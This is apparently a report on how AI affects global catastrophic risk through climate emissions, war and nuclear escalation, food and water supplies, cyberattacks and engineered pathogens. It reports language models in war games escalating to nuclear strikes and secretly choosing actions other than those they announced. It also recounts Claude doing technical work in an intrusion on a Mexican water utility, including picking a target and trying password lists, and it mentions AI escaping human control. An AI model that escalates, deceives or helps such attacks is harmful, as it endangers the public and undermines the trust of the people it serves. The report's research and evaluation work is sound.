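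People now emit about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, including emissions from clearing forests. If that continued until 2050, it would add almost 0.5°C to the warming that has already happened. In the harmful case, AI's 13.2 billion tonnes would account for about 1% of that additional warming. The world now emits that much CO2 in less than four months.

The effect on harvests would also be tiny. Zhao and colleagues estimate that maize yields fall by 7.4% for each degree of warming, so 0.006°C of warming would reduce them by about 0.04%. Even if a tipping point were close, AI's direct emissions would bring it forward by only a few months. The emissions AI could save would not do much to prevent dangerous warming by themselves either. According to IISD, a research institute, warming passes 1.5°C in every scenario of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, including those with very rapid cuts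 in emissions.

### Faster growth and new technology

AI's largest effects on the climate could be indirect. If AI makes workers more productive, economies grow faster and people buy more goods, heating and flights. The IEA estimates that this extra growth could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. If emissions rose by the same percentage, they would increase by about 400 million to 1.5 billion tonnes, and the top of that range would cancel all the emissions savings the agency thinks possible. Adding the upper figure to the harmful case would raise the extra warming by 2050 from 0.006°C to about 0.02°C, which is only about 4% of the warming expected over the period.

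The increase in emissions would probably be smaller, because much of the growth would be in services and in rich countries, where an extra dollar of output requires less energy. The agency found early signs of higher productivity in some sectors, but it also found that energy policy and technology affect demand far more than AI-driven growth would.

Faster discovery could have a larger effect in the other direction. If AI helped researchers develop solar cells, batteries and industrial processes so cheap that world emissions were a fifth lower from 2035 to 2050, the world would avoid about 126 billion tonnes of CO2 and almost 0.06°C of warming by 2050. That effect is larger than any in the table, and it would keep growing after 2050. But a material that works in a laboratory can take decades to reach most of the world. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and electric cars remained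 rare for another twenty years.

So far, there is more evidence of investment than of results. Venture capital for AI in industrial innovation almost doubled in 2025, according to the IEA. Data centres' demand for reliable power is also funding new energy technology. One operator recently ordered a battery project with four times the storage of the previous record, which could help make long-lasting storage cheaper for everyone. But the same demand is increasing orders for gas turbines, and a bill in the US Congress would limit environmental reviews for both fossil-fuel projects and data centres. These choices could commit countries to cleaner or dirtier electricity long after today's AI chips are obsolete.

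## AI's effect on war and nuclear escalation

AI's effect on war is much harder to estimate than its effect on the climate, since there is no standard unit for war risk like the tonne of CO2. It could also matter far more, because a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity within a few years, mostly through famine, whereas AI's emissions would barely change the temperature by 2050.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) thought autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, even by their low threshold of a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They saw much greater danger in the use of AI in or around nuclear forces.

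### AI on the battlefield

Most military uses of AI are in areas such as logistics and training, according to Maas and colleagues. Armies also use it to find targets and guide weapons. In February 2024, a US Central Command official said that machine learning had helped American forces find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. Two months later, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

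In Ukraine, both sides have drones that can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Militaries are also starting to use language models. In February 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to let the US military use its model, Grok, in classified systems, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

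These tools can make a war larger by letting an army strike more targets in a day. They might also make wars more likely, because leaders who send drones instead of soldiers risk fewer of their own people. But cheap drones help weaker countries defend themselves, which could deter an invasion. There is no good evidence that AI started any of these wars, which grew out of much older disputes.

It would be hard to kill a tenth of humanity with autonomous weapons alone. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that small killer drones could cost $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost $400. Killing 800 million people would then take 1.6 billion drones and $320 billion. A large military could afford that, but Ukraine, one of the biggest producers, makes only a few million small drones a year. The attacker would also have to deliver the drones all over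 the world while defenders shot them down.

### Six pathways to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely:

| Pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Automated nuclear decisions | A computer error launches missiles or picks the wrong targets |
| Human decisions under pressure | Fighting moves so fast that leaders have no time to check a warning |
| AI in supporting systems | A fault in an electricity grid or intelligence database spreads to nuclear command |
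| False information | Forged messages convince a leader that an attack is coming |
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | A government loses contact with its missiles and fears a first strike |
| Wider effects on the nuclear balance | AI finds hidden submarines, so striking first looks safer |

Most of these pathways could lead to a war that neither side wanted. Leaders might act on wrong information, or people and machines might together cause a launch that nobody had properly decided on. A third party could provoke a war between two others, for instance by hacking one side's command system. The last pathway, however, could lead a government to attack deliberately.

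### Human control of the launch decision

Automated launch is the most frightening pathway but probably the least likely at present. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have promised, in varying terms, to keep people in charge of any nuclear launch. The United States and China affirmed the principle together in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru.

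These commitments are political statements, and no inspector can check the software in another country's command centre. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is currently no way to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The commitments also cover only the final decision, so a president could keep full control of the launch order while relying on AI for the warning, the intelligence summary and the list of options.

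Late in the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead. Officers could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the country's missiles with only a few people involved. Some American commentators have called for an AI version, but senior US defence officials have rejected the idea. It would also be hard to train software to recognise targets such as mobile missile launchers, because few reliable images of them exist.

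### False alarms and the time to decide

People have come close to nuclear war by mistake several times without any help from AI:

| Date | What went wrong | What prevented escalation |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | US ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine, whose captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo | Another senior officer aboard objected |
| November 1979 | US warning computers showed a Soviet attack that came from a training program | Radars and satellites detected no missiles |
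| September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm |
| January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar | Operators saw that it was not heading for Russia |
| March 2022 | India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan | Pakistan did not retaliate |

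Historians disagree about how close some of these incidents came to war. Warning systems have failed in ways their designers did not expect, and so far someone with time to think has caught the error. AI with better image recognition might have distinguished sunlight from a missile in 1983. AI could also interpret warning data faster, which would leave leaders more of the roughly 30 minutes a missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States.

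However, AI could also remove the independent checks that stopped earlier false alarms. If a satellite system and a radar network each gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If one AI system interpreted both sets of data and made an error affecting both on one day in 10,000, it would produce a combined false alarm about every 27 years, even though it erred only one-tenth as often as either sensor.

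An officer might still doubt the combined report, as Petrov did, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles. But people tend to trust automated systems too much, and there is no data from a real nuclear attack to test these systems on. Maas and colleagues also point out that AI can add pressure even when it is not in use, because a government that merely believes its rival can act within seconds might hurry its own decision.

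### Hacked command systems and hidden forces

Nuclear command depends on satellites, communication links and electricity grids that also serve other purposes. In a conventional war, one side might use AI to find and attack weaknesses in the other's communications. If those communications also carried nuclear orders, the victim could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. It would have little time to find out who was responsible, so a hacker from a third country could also start a war this way. AI might also help defenders repair their systems, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

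AI could weaken deterrence by helping to find hidden missiles and submarines. A country is unlikely to strike first if its enemy can always retaliate, and submarines help to ensure retaliation because they are hard to find. Cheap autonomous drones with good sensors might make them easier to track. Yet a successful first strike would require near-perfect tracking. If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of five submarines at sea, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one survived, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

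AI may therefore do more harm by making governments fear a first strike than by making one succeed. A government that worried its submarines were vulnerable might build more weapons or keep its missiles ready to launch at shorter notice. Either response would make a false alarm more dangerous.

Rivalry over AI could create a new reason for war, and it is the clearest case in which AI could start a conflict rather than just speed one up. A country that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage from AI might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, which raises the stakes in an older dispute between China and the United States. Competition may also push armies to adopt AI systems before they are safe. No country is known to have gone to war over AI.

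### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play or advise national leaders. In the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated at first, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and most chose violent or nuclear actions in rare cases.

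Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added random accidents that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one.

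At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys cities. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although models sometimes reduced their level of violence.

Deadlines made a large difference. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game against the other models. When it faced defeat at a fixed time, it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

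All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases Payne's accident rule made GPT-5.2's already extreme moves more extreme. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Claude may have avoided all-out war through luck. That is a fair criticism of the comparison between models, because there were so few games. But luck does not explain the tactical strikes, which all three models often chose deliberately.

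How often AI models choose a nuclear strike in simulations depends partly on the set-up. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game where their side had nuclear weapons, the other side could not retaliate, and launching always won. Five models launched in most cases whatever the language of the prompt. Others launched less often, and their answers varied with the language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

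Jensen and colleagues, from the research institute CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight AI models for advice in 151 scenarios written by experts. Half of the scenarios concerned military crises, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

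GPT-5.2 took part in all three recent studies, with very different results:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis games with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | One move, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Multiple-choice advice to a named country | Under 2% of answers |

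The figures measure different things, but a model clearly has no single rate of nuclear use that researchers could apply to a real crisis. Touchent told the models to win and removed the main reason not to launch, while Jensen and colleagues offered realistic alternatives and set no winning condition.

Models can give different advice when asked the same question more than once. In the crisis scenarios, they gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of prompts. For 24%, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked only once might take the answer for a firm conclusion.

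### Models compared with people

A high rate of nuclear use in a game proves little unless people would use nuclear weapons less often in the same game. Payne and Touchent did not test human players, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) directly compared human experts with AI models. The study divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three older OpenAI models played the same crisis in separate games, each simulating a whole team's discussion. The players could choose among 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

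GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human players did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models' choices were no closer to people's. All three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon pick targets. The simulated teams rarely argued, whereas real teams might have disagreed, which can slow a crisis down. Describing every simulated player as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to their decisions.

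Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models are evidence about the models, not about human leaders. They also suggest that training data could explain why models escalate. Published work on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve at length but contains little about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. A model trained on such texts may take these statements at face value.

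These experiments are a good reason not to trust a language model's advice in a nuclear crisis. They cannot show how much such advice would raise the risk of war, because none of them measured how human leaders respond to it. A leader might ignore a reckless recommendation or accept it because it confirmed what the generals had already said.

### How AI could lower the risk

AI could help governments avoid wars as well as fight them. Besides improving missile warning, it can search satellite images for new missile silos and other signs that a country is breaking an arms agreement. Human inspectors would still have to count the warheads inside each missile, because satellites can't see them. There is also less to verify since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Software that finds mobile missiles to check a treaty could also help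 a country attack them.

Conflict forecasting could give diplomats and aid agencies more time to act. VIEWS, a system run by researchers at Uppsala University and PRIO, uses machine learning to predict deaths in armed conflict month by month, up to three years ahead. It relies heavily on where fighting has recently occurred. Such forecasts work fairly well for wars already under way but much less well for new wars in peaceful countries, where prevention would help most.

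New wars are hard to predict partly because they are rare. Suppose 150 countries are at peace and three will be at war within a year. A system that correctly flags 80% of future wars, and wrongly flags 10% of the countries that stay peaceful, would issue about 17 warnings, of which only two or three would be right. That could still justify sending a mediator to all 17 countries, but not troops. VIEWS forecasts deaths in conventional fighting, mostly within countries, so it would be little help in predicting whether two nuclear powers were about to attack each other.

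### How much of the risk comes from AI

Most of the danger of nuclear war existed before modern AI. Nuclear-armed states have about 12,000 warheads, and some keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. Maas and colleagues describe other trends that raise the risk, including worsening relations between major powers, the decline of arms control and the spread of very fast missiles. AI was not needed to start the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan.

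The shares of risk attributed to different causes overlap, so AI's share could be large even though these older causes are important. To be a main driver, AI would have to raise the risk of nuclear war by at least a third above what it would be without AI.

Suppose AI made crises between nuclear powers 5% more common and made each crisis 20% more likely to turn nuclear. The total risk would rise by 26%, and AI's attributable share would be 21%, just below the threshold. If better warning and monitoring then cut the total risk by 10%, AI's share would fall to 12%. These invented figures show how small effects on the speed and accuracy of decisions could add up to a risk that matters, even if AI starts few wars.

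On present evidence, AI probably adds only a little to the risk of nuclear war, mainly by speeding up crises that begin for other reasons. Armies use it widely in conventional fighting, but there is no public evidence that any country has given it authority to launch nuclear weapons, and modern AI caused none of the known close calls. This assessment is uncertain because governments keep their warning and command systems secret. AI's share of the risk could rise above a quarter if several nuclear powers came to depend on it for warning and intelligence, or if competition over AI brought the United States and China to war.

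## AI's effect on food and water supplies

AI's effect on food and water supplies matters because hunger could turn a war into a global catastrophe. AI makes these supplies safer in some ways and more fragile in others. Researchers have measured some of the benefits, mainly in weather forecasting. The dangers are attacks on the computers that run water, power and food systems, and mistakes that many firms make at once because they rely on the same model. Data centres' water use also matters a great deal in a few places, though hardly at all worldwide.

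### How AI forecasts the weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move between them over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date, which requires a supercomputer. Developers train most AI weather models on decades of past weather, without physics equations, to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead. Each prediction then becomes the starting point for the next. Some models are hybrids, such as Google's NeuralGCM, which calculates large-scale air movements with physics and smaller processes with a neural network.

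*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models are now often more accurate than physics-based ones on common measures, and need far less computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, using about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Lower costs could help most in poor countries, where next-day forecasts have in some cases been worse than week-ahead forecasts in rich ones.

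AI weather models need little computing power to run, but they still depend on weather stations and satellites because each forecast starts from the current weather. They may also do badly in conditions absent from their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that ECMWF's physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models did. This weakness is serious for catastrophic risk because the worst harvests would probably follow unprecedented weather. For example, a model trained on weather under normal sunlight would be a poor guide to the next growing season after a nuclear war.

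### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Indian farmers who rely on rain need to know when the monsoon will properly begin. If they sow after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the seedlings can die. Until recently, public forecasts gave them either a date for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south, or a few days' notice of its progress.

Masiwal and colleagues tested how well six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model predicted the start dates of the 2019 to 2024 monsoons. In India's main monsoon farming zone, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead had errors about two days smaller than simply using the average start date from past years. At 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than that average. No model was best everywhere, and the physics-based model was among the strongest. AI's advantage here was therefore mainly that it needed less computing, which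 let researchers rerun the models on monsoons as far back as 1965 and check them against many more seasons.

Farmers also know whether the rain has started, which a simple average leaves out. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, give an example from central India. If the monsoon has not arrived by 26 June, past dates alone suggest a 9% chance that it will start in the following week. Accounting for the delay raises the chance to 42%. A forecast is worth sending only if it is more accurate than the estimate that accounts for the delay, and the AI models alone could not achieve this beyond one week.

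Aitken and colleagues therefore combined two AI models with a statistical model built on 124 years of rain-gauge records. They judged the combined forecast partly by its Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If the rain comes in that week, a 42% forecast scores (1 − 0.42)², or 0.34, and a 9% forecast scores 0.83. For 2000–2024, the combined forecast was 5–10% better than one based only on past dates.

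In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent these forecasts by text message to 38 million farmers in 13 states. That year's monsoon was hard to forecast because it reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, and their Brier score was about 20% better than that of forecasts based on past dates. But in seven areas the rain began before any forecast went out, and in five others one forecast went out one to three days too late. Aitken and colleagues excluded those late forecasts from their accuracy figures.

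The ministry later surveyed farmers by telephone in two states and reported that 31–52% had changed their planting decisions. The survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have changed their plans anyway. The evidence that farmers respond to such forecasts in general is better. In an earlier study described in Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, farmers who learned that the season would be shorter than they expected planted less land. Planting less protects a family from losing its savings but does not increase the harvest, so an accurate forecast can make millions of households safer while adding little to the world's food supply.

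AI may also raise crop yields, although the evidence is thinner. In a project in the Indian state of Telangana, 7,000 chilli farmers received AI-based advice, soil tests and help with sales, and the organisers reported a 21% rise in yields. It is hard to say how much of the rise came from AI rather than the soil tests and sales help. Breeders use machine learning to choose promising plants from their DNA, which can save seasons of field trials, but much larger world harvests are so far only a forecast. Software that waters crops more precisely can save water on a given field, but farmers often use the savings to irrigate more land, so the river or aquifer may be left with no more water than before.

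### Predicting hunger

Aid agencies measure hunger mainly through household surveys, which are slow and sometimes impossible in a war. Martini and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning can guide food security efforts when primary data are not available*, used information such as rainfall, food prices and fighting to estimate hunger where surveys were missing. Their models explained up to 81% of the variation in how many people were eating too little.

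Predicting future hunger is harder. In *Predicting food crises using news streams*, Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023) searched 11.2 million news articles for early signs of food crises, such as crop pests or displaced families. This improved predictions for individual districts in 21 countries up to 12 months ahead. But hunger changes slowly in most places, so a forecast that next season will resemble this one is usually right. A useful system therefore has to predict sudden crises, and there are far fewer of those to test it on.

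A warning also needs funding to be useful. In July 2020, the United Nations sent cash to families in Bangladesh shortly before a flood peaked, because a conventional forecast had passed a threshold that officials had agreed in advance. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that these families were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. There is no comparably good evidence that an AI prediction of a food crisis has brought aid sooner. Somalia had months of warning before its famine of 2010–12, and more accurate predictions would not have made donors pay earlier.

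### Attacks on water, power and food systems

In November 2023, hackers took over a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff ran the station by hand until they could fix the controller. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* reports that the controller was connected to the internet with its factory password. US agencies blamed a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group compromised at least 75 controllers of the same make, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems. In January 2024, another group guessed a password in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a water tank overflow for at least half an hour.

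The attacks of 2026 were more dangerous. Hackers linked to Iran have disrupted controllers at American water, energy and local government sites since at least March, according to the FBI, CISA and NSA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They disabled some of the logic that shuts equipment down or raises an alarm, so a plant could become unsafe without its operators noticing. Iran was also the main suspect in a later wave of attacks, which hit 30 community water systems in Minnesota in July. By mid-August the attacks had reached at least 12 states and some towns had told residents to boil their water, according to Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure* (2026).

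Attackers have also disrupted power and food supplies without needing modern AI. Hackers cut electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in December 2015. In 2021, criminals briefly shut down much of the American business of JBS, the world's largest meat producer, which paid them $11 million.

AI has since begun to help attackers. In August 2026, US agencies warned of an "active threat" to Siemens controllers in energy, water and farming, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. The agencies said AI had sharply reduced the skill and time needed to write the attack tools, which is different from AI choosing and attacking targets by itself.

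In the best-documented case, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. Although the attacker had shown no particular interest in the utility's industrial systems, Claude identified a server that linked them to the office network, judged it a valuable target and tried lists of likely passwords, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. None of the passwords worked, and investigators found no sign that the attacker reached the equipment that runs the water supply. Dragos, a security company that sells protection for such equipment and could gain from exaggerating the threat, concluded that current AI gives attackers no new abilities against industrial systems and mostly helps them find those systems faster.

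### What the official tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can carry out whole cyberattacks on simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of these simulations. One is an attack on a company network, with 32 steps from entry to full control, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

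In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the company attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it failed the industrial one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck on the ordinary computer network rather than on the industrial equipment, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack that equipment. A newer version soon completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models had since beaten that trend.

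These simulated networks were easier to attack than a well-run utility's. AISI gave the models network access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Real plants also vary widely, and their staff can often switch to manual control. But many small utilities are closer to the simulation than to a well-defended company. According to Hammer, federal inspectors found that over 70% of the American water systems they checked between September 2023 and May 2024 were breaking basic security rules.

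AI can help defenders find the same weaknesses, although a town with no computer staff may have nobody to fix them. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) calls for federal support for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. Changing a factory password would have stopped the Aliquippa attack, whether or not AI was involved.

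The greatest danger is that AI will let a few people attack many places at once. Suppose a country has 100 repair teams, and each can restore one utility a day. After 30 attacks, every town has its water back within a day. After 3,000, the last towns wait a month, even though each attack did no more damage than before. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so 3,000 would be 6% of them. Known attacks have killed nobody. AI-assisted attacks on water and food seem very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity by themselves, but they could add substantially to the deaths during a war or a worldwide food shortage, when repair crews and spare grain are already scarce.

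### When many firms use the same model

Firms' use of AI can also disrupt food supplies without any attack. If grain traders, shipping companies and governments rely on the same AI model, they will all be exposed to the same errors. Using different models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

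Suppose ten large grain importers each try to predict a shortage so that they can buy early. A shared model is more accurate than their separate forecasts:

| Forecasts | Chance that a given importer misses the shortage | Chance that at least five of the ten miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent forecasts | 10% | 0.16% |
| One shared forecast | 5% | 5% |

Each importer halves its own risk by switching to the shared model, but the chance that at least half of them are unprepared for a shortage at the same time rises about thirtyfold. No importer would see this increase in its own results. A false prediction of a shortage would be just as troublesome, because all ten importers would buy at once and drive up the price, as rice importers did in 2007–08.

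Even a correct AI forecast of crop losses could lead to hoarding or conflict. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) describes an imagined AI system that predicts maize yields will fall by a fifth within five years in a region that grows a tenth of the world's maize. The loss would be only 2% of the world harvest, but prices might jump at once and growers might hoard their stocks. A powerful country that expected heavy losses might even seize a weaker neighbour's farmland. This thought experiment leaves out the benefit of the warning, which is that five years' notice and higher prices would give farmers elsewhere the time and a reason to plant more maize.

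No known food crisis has come from a shared AI model. The closest precedents involve other software, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Weather forecasting already has some of the same weakness, because developers train most AI weather models on the same reconstruction of past weather. Masiwal and colleagues note that this reconstruction has known flaws in its rainfall data, so agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it appears. India's monsoon forecasts were less exposed to these flaws because they also used rain-gauge records.

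### Water for data centres

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, and the power stations that supply them often need cooling water too. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, well or pipe. Consumption is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) projected both for AI worldwide in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, including the water used to generate its electricity:

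| Cubic metres a year | Withdrawn | Consumed |
|---|---|---|
| World farming | About 2,800 billion | More than 1,000 billion |
| AI in 2027 (projection) | 4.2–6.6 billion | 0.38–0.60 billion |
| AI compared with farming | 0.15–0.24% | Less than 0.06% |

The projection is several years old, and AI has grown quickly since then. But in 2025 the IEA estimated that all data centres would consume about 1.2 billion cubic metres of water in 2030, only around 0.1% of what farming consumes. Cutting farm water use by 1% would save several times as much water as data centres consume.

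The effect on local water supplies can be much larger. In 2021, Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in a dry part of Oregon, used about 1.3 million cubic metres of water, more than a quarter of the city's total. That volume is roughly one two-millionth of what the world's farms withdraw in a year, and would irrigate only about 200 hectares.

A large local water user can become a problem in a drought. Suppose a town can draw 5 million cubic metres of water in a normal year and 3.5 million in a drought year. Its households need 3 million and its data centre needs 1 million. The town has enough in a normal year, but in a drought year it is half a million short because of the data centre. Data centres also need the most cooling in hot weather, when rivers are often lowest. Companies can use treated wastewater or air cooling instead, though air cooling usually takes more electricity.

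A local water shortage is also less likely to spread than a grain shortage. Water is too heavy to ship far cheaply, so a data centre that drains a town's wells does not raise the price of water on another continent. Data centres can make life harder in a dry district without adding noticeably to the risk of global catastrophe.

### Who gets the benefits

The people most at risk of hunger are often the least able to benefit from AI. More than half of those who faced acute hunger in 2025 lived in countries where conflict was the main cause. An AI monsoon forecast is little help to farmers driven off their land by soldiers. Forecasts could help more in countries where weather is the main cause of hunger, if they arrive in time and farmers can act on them.

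India had over a century of rainfall records and an agriculture ministry that could reach tens of millions of farmers by text message, advantages that many poorer countries lack. When Aitken and colleagues trained their statistical model on fewer years of data, the combined forecast lost little accuracy, so the method might also work in regions with shorter records, such as East Africa. It may be harder to make up for a shortage of money and staff, which governments need to test forecasts locally and send them out on a large scale, as Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, explained in *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*.

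Private companies may not fill the gap, because the customers who can pay for detailed forecasts are mostly large farms, traders and insurers. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues cite critics who fear that such services will let the rich protect themselves from climate change, or even profit from it, while others suffer. A trader who learns of a coming drought before the farmers do can buy their grain cheaply and sell it back to them at a higher price after the harvest fails.

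Even free forecasting services can disappear when their funding stops. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government has funded since the 1980s, went offline for months in 2025 after it froze foreign aid. Aid agencies lost one of their main sources of hunger forecasts while famine continued in Sudan.

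## Hazards that AI adds and its strain on institutions

AI could contribute to a global catastrophe even if the climate were stable and there were no wars. Someone might use it to help create a new disease, or AI systems might escape human control. AI might also gradually weaken the governments that respond to disasters. Most high estimates of AI risk are based on these three routes rather than on AI's effect on harvests or border disputes. These routes are also the hardest to study, because none has yet killed large numbers of people.

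### Engineered pathogens

Disease is one of the few things that could kill a tenth of humanity within a few years without a war. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed perhaps 50 million people, almost 3% of the world's population. An engineered virus could be worse, because its makers could try to combine harmful features that rarely occur together in nature.

AI could make the early research for a biological weapon easier. A language model can explain scientific papers, help plan experiments and suggest why one has failed. But the makers would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and they would have to test the weapon, produce enough of it and spread it before anyone noticed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, yet its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 killed nobody.

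Small improvements at several stages can multiply into a larger one. Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of getting through planning, 5% through the laboratory work, 10% through production and 20% through release. About one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. If AI raises the chance of success to 100% in planning and from 5% to 7% in the laboratory, about one in 700 succeeds. AI's attributable share of successful attacks is then 64%, although nearly all attempts still fail.

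Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the laboratory stage in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters off. The others could use only the internet. The novices received no instruction and had to work out how to do tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

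The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong chemicals, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

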